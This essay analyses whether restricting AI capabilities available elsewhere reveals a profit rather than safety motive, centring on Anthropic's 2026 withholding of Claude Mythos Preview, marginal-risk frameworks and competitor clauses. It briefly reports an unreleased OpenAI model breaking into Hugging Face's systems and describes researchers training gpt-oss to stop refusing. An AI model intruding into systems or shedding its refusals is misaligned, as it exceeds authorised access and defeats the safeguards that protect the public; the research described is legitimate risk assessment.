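# Restricting AI capabilities that are already available elsewhere as evidence about motive

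## What the test says and where it arose

When a company or government limits access to an AI capability and gives safety as its reason, critics often ask whether people can already get the same capability elsewhere. If a rival sells it, or anyone can download a model that has it, the critics argue that the limit protects nobody and that there is probably another reason for it. This way of judging the motive for a restriction is called the availability test. It distinguishes a safety motive, which is a wish to reduce harm to others, from an advantage motive, which is a wish to gain revenue, market position or control over others. An organisation can have both motives at once, which makes the test harder to apply.

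Much of the recent argument goes back to a decision that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced on April 7, 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic built a general-purpose language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and decided not to offer it to the public. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the technical document that accompanied the model, attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities over Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was worried specifically about hacking. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, with at least one in each major operating system and browser.

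The company gave two reasons for holding the model back. One was to give the people who maintain important software time to find and fix their flaws before other developers reached the same level. Anthropic expected that to happen before long, and thought some of those developers might be less careful. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post by Anthropic staff, wrote that security tools have mostly ended up helping defenders more than attackers. Fuzzers, which feed a program masses of random input until it crashes, raised the same fears when they were new and are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expected language models to help defenders more in the long run too, but thought attackers could come out ahead in the short run if developers released such models carelessly.

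The other reason was a lack of safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring intended to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic wanted better safeguards before it widely released any model of this class, and planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available.

Access went instead to the members of Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million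 in donations to open-source security groups, and it promised a public report within 90 days. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The Miami Herald reported that the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times without getting access, because the two had not agreed on how to share the model, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency had not received it either.

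A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quoted a line from the system card in which Anthropic denied that the decision stemmed from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The restriction was therefore a matter of judgement, and outsiders could reasonably wonder what the company's reasons were.

Anthropic also did not claim that it could keep the capability out of circulation for long. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, another post by Anthropic staff, that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available in six to twelve months. The company claimed that the restriction would provide a head start. A rival model would count against that claim only if it already had the capability in April, so one that caught up in the autumn would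 be consistent with it.

### Forms of access restriction

An access restriction is any limit on who may use a model or on what the model will do for them. Anthropic restricted Mythos in several ways over half a year. In April 2026 it withheld the model from the public and gave vetted access to chosen organisations. In June it released a successor in two configurations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card* describes Fable 5 as the configuration for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 as the configuration for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three tiers of vetted access for which security teams can apply. A government can go further and ban access by law, as the United States temporarily did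 in June through export controls on both successor models.

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than simply refusing them. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one to imitate it. Limiting distillation serves both motives, because it can keep dangerous skills from spreading and it also keeps competitors from copying a product cheaply. At first, users were notified of every kind of downgrade except those for distillation. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that AI researchers saw the silence as an attempt to hamstring open-source research and mislead users, and that Anthropic apologised and made the downgrade visible two days after the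 release.

All these forms depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Critics of a restriction therefore tend to point to open-weight models in particular, since a rival company that sells the same capability can still screen its customers or withdraw the capability later.

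### The first suspicions

People were suspicious of this kind of announcement before Mythos. In 2019 OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2, an early language model, saying it was too dangerous for the public. One of Schneier's readers (discussed below) dismissed the Mythos warning as the same marketing hype.

Three days after Anthropic's announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that some analysts attributed such limited releases to marketing. Nolan also reported a more specific doubt among researchers, that much of what Mythos could do might already be possible with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download. The evidence was a test by the security firm AISLE in which, when given the relevant pieces of code, such models spotted several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In its strongest form, the critics'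 argument is that if older or cheaper models can do the same things, withholding Mythos doesn't hinder attackers, but it deprives defenders outside the chosen group of a useful tool. The only remaining reasons to restrict it would then be publicity and the power to choose who gets access.

People often cite the security technologist Bruce Schneier for this argument, but his position was more mixed. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, wrote on April 13: "This is very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked." He complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically, and he cited AISLE's work with older, cheaper public models. But he also accepted that the new models wrote effective exploits without human help, and he thought the people who were panicking were right about the problem, if not about its exact timing. He argued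 that the danger did not come from Mythos Preview alone, which fits poorly with the conclusion that there was no danger to restrict.

Four days later he republished *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay written with David Lie, in which they called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". They objected, however, that a private company was deciding by itself which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that it had published too little for anyone to check its judgement. For instance, they wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms. Schneier's tone had hardened by June, when *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers found the timing of "all the hype" suspiciously close to Anthropic's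 stock-market flotation, but Schneier himself did not make that charge.

Other specialists also separated the publicity from the substance. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said that a large fraction of his academic colleagues saw more or less what they had expected. He still advised every defender to take the model seriously. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in the same article that organisations rarely suffer commercially for predicting calamity. That is a reason to discount alarming statements somewhat, whoever makes them, but it does not show whether a particular alarm is false.

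### Vulnerabilities and exploits

Whether other models could "do the same things" depends on whether that means finding vulnerabilities or building exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. An attacker needs both, and turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work.

A 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, shows the gap between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table recording which slice owns each block of the picture. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no owner yet". Ordinary video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number. But if someone constructs a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535, because the count starts at zero. The program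 then mistakes an empty position for a real neighbour, writes to memory it should not touch, and crashes. The vulnerability is real, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. By contrast, the model wrote a working attack on the FreeBSD operating system that gave a stranger on the network full control of the machine.

Anthropic's main evidence of a jump in capability was Mythos Preview's success at writing exploits. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Engineers at the company with no formal security training asked for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. In May, Cheng and colleagues named this ability to build complete attacks as one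 of the main reasons for the limited release.

Outside evaluators broadly supported that part of the story. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a step up over previous frontier models, with the significant gains coming in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and judged the model a large advance in developing exploits. It was much less sure about finding vulnerabilities, partly because Glasswing had paid for so much searching that the many newly found flaws might reflect the spending more than the model. Schneier's denial in June concerned finding flaws, so it may be right or nearly right without undermining Anthropic's stated worry. Showing that a cheap model can find the same bugs does not refute the claim about attacks.

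### Effect, justification and sincerity

The debate over Mythos mixes three questions. The first is whether the restriction reduces harm, compared with what would happen without it. The second is whether the restriction is justified, given its drawbacks, the alternatives and the standing of whoever imposes it. The third is whether the people who imposed it acted for the reason they gave.

The answers can differ, and several of the writers on Mythos gave different ones. None of the positions below requires believing that Anthropic was lying. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, granted on the day of the announcement that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought the caution was warranted, because credible security professionals were independently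 raising the alarm and trusted teams could use the extra time. Schneier and Lie credited Anthropic with good faith but denied that a company should make such decisions alone. The Stimson Center doubted the long-run effect because other models would catch up, and it thought the effort of limiting access should go to patching and resilience instead. It too saw no malice in Anthropic's decision, and it allowed that a temporary restriction may have been the right choice. Some open-source developers whom Nolan described thought the restriction did harm, because it kept a good tool from most of the people who could have used it for defence.

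The availability test bears directly on a restriction's effect. If an attacker can already download a model that builds the same exploits as reliably and cheaply, withholding another one changes little for that attacker. The test also bears in part on whether the restriction is justified, because a restriction that prevents no harm has only drawbacks. But a restriction that does prevent some harm is not necessarily justified, since its drawbacks may still be too great or it may shut out the wrong people.

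Sincerity is harder to establish, because it depends on what the decision-makers believed at the time. A company can honestly think its model is far ahead and be wrong about its rivals. The Firefox figures, for example, compare Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own earlier model, so they show why its staff were alarmed but not how much they knew about what others could do. A company can also face a real danger and be delighted with the publicity. The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026) quotes an interview in which Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for such risks, said the company was not really sure how such models should be released. That sounds like a person deciding under uncertainty, though a company with something to sell might say it too. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports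 that in October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record partly by saying it had held Mythos back for four months for safety. Outsiders cannot inspect the motive behind a statement like that. They can test a rival's model, but inferring anything about motive from the result requires further assumptions about what Anthropic knew, believed and stood to gain.

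## Marginal risk: the harm added to what already exists

A restriction reduces harm only if people would do more damage with the model than they will do without it. Researchers call that difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a company releases an AI capability minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The expected harm without the release is rarely zero, because people can already do damage with search engines, hacking tools and other companies' models. Absolute risk is the total expected harm with the release, including the harm that would happen anyway.

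Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attacks a year using a model that anyone can download. One attack in ten succeeds and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A company considers releasing a second model that is equally good at hacking. Criminals would switch to it for half of their attacks, with the same rate of success, and the publicity would attract ten newcomers who make one attack each a year. Expected harm would rise to $101 million. Criminals would use the new model in 510 attacks and cause $51 million of damage with it, but withholding it would prevent only $1 million of harm, which is its marginal risk.

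If there were no downloadable model and the original criminals succeeded in only one of every hundred attacks with ordinary tools, they would cause $10 million of harm a year. The company's release would raise that to $101 million, so the marginal risk would be $91 million, even though the company's model is the same as before.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, described broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, so that any intervention is in proportion to the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists heightened marginal risk among the features that make a risk worth covering in a developer's safety rules. It says a model that is only about as effective as existing tools does not heighten marginal risk.

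### The six steps of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

The best-known method for assessing marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which examines how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse. A few of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The paper adapts threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. One of its worked examples is the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities automatically, which is close to the dispute over Mythos.

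The analyst first identifies the threat by specifying the misuse, who would attempt it, how, and with what resources. For automated vulnerability detection, the attackers range from lone hackers to states. The second step is to assess the existing risk, meaning what these attackers can do without open-weight models. Attackers had long used fuzzers and free toolkits such as Metasploit, and they need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. The third step is to describe the existing defences. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose the whole system, pay outsiders to report bugs, and can run the same search tools themselves.

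The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. A closed model would be easier to monitor, but they doubted that monitoring would reliably catch attackers, since defenders also ask models to look for flaws. The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend against any new risk. Defenders could add language models to their own tools, and researchers had already used such models to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzer. The final step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved.

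They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of people made without their consent. Users can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, non-experts find such models much easier to use than Photoshop, and many run on a phone. People had already suffered harm, and plausible defences looked hard to carry out.

The low estimate for vulnerability detection was reasonable in 2024, but it is not a good argument against the Mythos restriction. It depended on the assumption about attack and defence, and the jump in exploit writing two years later casts doubt on that assumption. It also covered only finding flaws. The researchers criticised the habit of lumping different cyber threats together and said that malware creation needed a separate analysis.

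Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven gave no evidence of marginal risk. A typical gap was in biology, where a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so does the internet. The researchers added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish that open models increase the risk. By the same reasoning, it doesn't establish that open models leave the risk unchanged, which people who cite the paper in favour of openness sometimes forget.

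The US government soon used the same idea. A 2023 executive order had told the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The report, published in July 2024 by the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), compared open-weight models with closed ones and with other technology, and concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time. It left future restrictions open and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what its staff had seen in tests, it instead put the burden on those who wanted release.

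### The choice of baseline

The baseline is whatever the analyst assumes people would use if the developer did not release the model. Much of the disagreement about marginal risk is about which baseline to use.

Compared with web search, a model adds little risk by reciting facts about a pathogen but a lot by building a working exploit. Comparison with a rival's closed model is more complicated, because what people can get from that model depends on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since users do get around their safeguards. Comparison with open-weight models avoids that complication because attackers can remove the safeguards, which makes it the hardest baseline for anyone defending a restriction.

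Developers often compare a new model with their own previous one instead, because they have all the data for it. Anthropic did this in its Firefox experiment. Estimating marginal risk from that result also requires knowing how well the best model outside Anthropic would have done on the same task.

Marginal risk also depends on the date of the baseline. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which one they mean. By the end of 2026, a new model could add a great deal to what people could do in 2023 but almost nothing to what they could do the month before. Critics of a restriction usually compare the model with what was already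 available just before its release, while a developer who calls its model dangerous may be comparing it with the technology of 2023.

### Measuring marginal risk

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, compared models with one another. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model after downloading it. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired kind of answer. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. Next they trained it for biology, with a web browser and specialised data, and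 for hacking, with 264 puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program.

The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. On tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It scored below o3 on all the hacking tests. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle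 to solve three quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles.

So the same model added almost nothing compared with o3, and a little in biology compared with the other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding. The researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was. But they also used a fairly small set of training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

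Test scores also measure harm only indirectly. The malicious training raised gpt-oss above the experts' score on long written questions about biological threats, but the model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Someone who gets good written answers from a model may not be able to do the laboratory work.

Researchers can measure this more directly with an uplift study, in which they give people the model and see what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is stronger evidence than a written test, since the participants had to do the physical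 work themselves. But a trial of that size can miss a moderate benefit, and its models were well behind the best ones by the end of 2026. The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from a model than they did.

Comparing people who have AI help with people who have none measures the effect of having AI at all. To test whether withholding a particular model prevents harm, researchers would have to give that model to one group and the best freely available model to another. This experiment is harder because the difference between two good models is likely to be smaller than the difference between a good model and none, and researchers need more participants to detect a smaller difference.

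### Competitor clauses in safety policies

Some developers' safety policies take into account what rivals release. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would rigorously confirm that the situation had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

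In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on August 18 that it was rewriting the document. By then it had concluded that its forthcoming Astra system might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The revision may change or remove the clause.

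Anthropic has changed its position several times on when a competitor's actions would justify loosening its own restrictions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces the earlier versions. In 2023, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

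Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) goes further and no longer commits the company to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level whatever others do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence, though it adds that this has not happened yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes keeping or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic commits to staying in line with the stricter measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

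GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the version that introduced this change, argues that it is better for the company to be honest about such limits than to make promises it would not keep. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Williams and colleagues found related provisions at four other companies in October 2025. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy allowed it to relax security for a model if its capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. This is the simplest use of the idea, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when similar ones are public. Meta counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. Microsoft measured what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models.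 Amazon's policy mentioned publicly available research and existing tools such as internet search.

The brief doubted that companies could establish the facts on which this reasoning depends, though it accepted that the reasoning is intuitive, since there seems little point in precautions that don't make the world appreciably safer. A company would have to show that the rival's model really has the dangerous capability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Companies find it difficult to establish whether even their own models have a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret, and a company under competitive pressure is likely to underestimate them.

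For some kinds of harm, another unsafe model adds to the total risk even when similar models already exist. If one chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second that does the same exposes more people to it. The marginal-risk argument works best for deliberate misuse, where a determined attacker can choose the least protected model. Even there, it depends on the attacker knowing about that model and being able to switch to it easily.

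### The ratchet objection

Critics object that when each model is compared only with existing ones, small increases in harm can add up to a total that nobody would have approved at the start. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises expected harm by no more than 2 percent above its current level. After 35 releases that each raise it by the full 2 percent, expected harm has doubled even though every developer has obeyed the rule, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one careless developer gives all the others a reason to lower their safeguards at once.

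Several developers can also use one another as an excuse at the same time. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little because the other model is available, although harm would fall sharply if both withdrew their models. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

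The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes the objection in moral terms, arguing that a laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused by the fact that another laboratory is just as careless. The post also points out that a developer can bring any increase under the limit by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1 percent a month add 10 percent between them. It originally claimed that the marginal risk from one of three to ten leading developers should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reader showed that it could be far lower, using an example in which each of three developers has an 80 percent chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10 percent chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.28 percent. With two developers it would be 86.4 percent, so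 the third adds less than three percentage points. The author accepted the correction, which if anything strengthens the objection, because one developer's marginal risk can look small enough to ignore even when catastrophe is very likely.

Even people who rely on marginal risk take the problem seriously. After finding a small marginal risk for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any single big step. They advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

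One remedy is to limit total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* calls for a stable threshold of tolerable risk, fixed before models are compared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation standard as an example from another industry. Under that standard, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. European transport regulators compare new systems with old ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so their baseline does not slip. Setting a limit for AI requires estimating absolute risk, which Williams and colleagues point out is generally harder to measure than marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data.

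A fixed baseline is easier to apply. In its threshold for models that help create novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic asks what a well-funded team could do with the model that it could not do otherwise, and suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best models of 2023. This prevents each new release from resetting the standard. But almost every later model will look dangerous against that baseline, even one that adds nothing to what people can already download. A developer can use the fixed baseline to track how much the danger has grown since 2023, though it needs a current baseline to work out whether holding back its next model would help.

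Other replies rely on monitoring and better defences. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts that small increases compound across releases, and recommends that developers periodically review whether the accumulated trend calls for a different threshold. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese developer that itself releases open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. That is true where defenders can act quickly, as when a software company patches a flaw before anyone exploits it, but much less so for a biological weapon.

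Anthropic's argument can also be read as a reply to the ratchet objection. Anthropic accepts that total risk is what matters, but denies that one company can control it by holding itself to a standard that its rivals ignore. This seems right for a company with several equally capable rivals. The argument is much weaker for a company in the lead, because its release would itself raise the baseline for everyone else. Anthropic believed it was in the lead when it withheld Mythos Preview.

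Marginal risk therefore measures how much danger a release would add. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework to inform decisions about releasing models, and they called it incomplete even for that purpose because it does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. None of its six steps deals with a developer's reasons. A finding of low marginal risk means that withholding the model would prevent little harm, but it does not show why the developer withheld it.

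## The argument from a matched capability to a doubtful motive

Critics who doubt the motive for a restriction seldom set out every step of their reasoning. In full, it runs from a comparison between models to a judgement about people:

1. Another accessible model already has the restricted capability, with similar reliability, autonomy and cost. In other words, the capability is matched.
2. Restricting it therefore prevents little harm.
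3. The restrictor knows this.
4. Someone who wanted to reduce harm would not bear the cost of a restriction that prevents so little.
5. Someone seeking revenue, market position or control would impose the restriction anyway.

The critics conclude that the restrictor was probably seeking advantage. The premises describe how people with each motive usually behave, so even if all five are true, they only make the conclusion more likely.

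*Model Panic*, an article from the American think tank R Street Institute, argues for the first two premises. It reports that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the security firms Vidoc and AISLE got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. Anthropic had therefore controlled access to one model while the capability spread outside the group. These results are better evidence about finding flaws than about building attacks, which was Anthropic's main worry. But even if R Street is right, its argument does not reach the critics' conclusion. It says that the limited release seemed responsible at the time and that the later results do not show Mythos was overhyped. It objects that such restrictions fail and push users towards Chinese models.

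Inferring "little harm" from a match also needs some care. R Street asks whether a restriction controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Having to look elsewhere would hardly slow a professional criminal group, but it may stop an amateur who cannot get several models to work together.

One model may match another because it was copied from it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, describes the case of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16. Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on an industrial scale. If he was right, K3 was as good as it was partly because Anthropic had released Fable, and a critic could not use K3 to show that withholding Fable would have been pointless. The allegation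 may overstate how much Fable contributed, since the export controls had kept it offline for 18 of the 37 days between the two releases.

### What the restrictor believed

The charge of insincerity depends mostly on the third premise, for which critics offer the least evidence. Whether a company acted in bad faith depends on what it believed when it restricted its model, so an honest mistake about rivals is no sign of bad faith. A company that believed a free model was just as dangerous would need to explain the restriction, even if the free model later proved much weaker.

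At the time, Anthropic described its lead as temporary. The blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that on June 2, when the company extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, it repeated its forecast that others might catch up within six to twelve months. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at building exploits. That was about six months after the original decision, so the forecast was roughly right.

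These statements are only weak evidence of what Anthropic believed, because a company that wanted to seem far ahead of its rivals would have said much the same. Outside tests add a little support. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time, and Scientific American reports that no model could complete those tasks before April 2025. Anyone who saw such results had reason to be alarmed. But the results show how much models had improved in a year, not how Anthropic's rivals compared, so its belief about them in April 2026 could still have been careless or false.

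AISLE's test appeared after the announcement, so it is not evidence of what Anthropic knew beforehand. But the press was reporting it within three days, which shows that a comparison with cheap models was quick to make, and critics can fairly ask why Anthropic had not published one. Failing to check is a different fault from lying, but it has some bearing on motive, because someone who wants publicity has less reason to look for a rival model than someone who wants to know whether a restriction will work. A check like AISLE's would not have settled much, though, because AISLE tested only whether the models could spot flaws.

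If a company continues a restriction, later evidence becomes more relevant because the company now knows more than it did at the start. Its conduct after rivals catch up can therefore be better evidence of its motive than its first announcement.

### What a safety motive would pay for

The less sure people motivated by safety are that a capability is matched elsewhere, the more cost they would accept to restrict it. Suppose a company is 90 percent sure that a free model is as dangerous as its own. If the company is wrong, withholding its model would prevent $2 billion of damage. With a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the expected benefit of withholding is $200 million, and a company that cared about the public's losses as much as its own would withhold the model at any cost below that. The fourth premise therefore holds only if the restrictor is nearly certain of the match or the restriction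 is very expensive. It also leaves out people who refuse on moral grounds to supply a dangerous tool, even if others supply it.

In October, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, including delaying the general release of Mythos-class models from February to June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as Constantin reports. He also said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it.

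If Anthropic gave up as much by delaying as Amodei claimed, the delay is good evidence of a safety motive, because people who only want an advantage do not usually give it away. But Amodei was answering a critic in public and had a strong reason to make the sacrifice sound large. His claim also assumes that Anthropic had a lead. If rivals already had the capability in April, the sacrifice must have been lost sales instead, which are harder to estimate because Glasswing members became paying customers once their credits ran out.

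Anthropic gave investors a different emphasis in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, published five days after Amodei's post. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who writes often about AI risk, read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Executives addressing safety advocates tend to stress sacrifice, and companies selling shares tend to stress profit, so neither account helps much in judging Anthropic's motives in April.

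### A comparison of likelihoods

The fifth premise is easier to judge if the whole argument is put in terms of probability. An observer starts with some opinion about the company's main motive, before considering the restriction. The observer then asks how likely the company would be to restrict a matched capability under each motive. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the restriction = odds before × (chance of restricting under a safety motive ÷ chance of restricting under an advantage motive)

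Suppose an observer initially thinks safety is twice as likely as advantage to be the main motive, or odds of 2 to 1. Suppose also that a company moved by safety would restrict a matched capability 30 percent of the time, since it would usually see little point, and that a company moved by advantage would do so 60 percent of the time, because the announcement brings it attention. After a restriction, the odds are 2 × (0.3 ÷ 0.6) = 1, so the two motives are equally likely. The restriction has made the observer more suspicious, as the critics say it should, but it has not made advantage the more likely motive.

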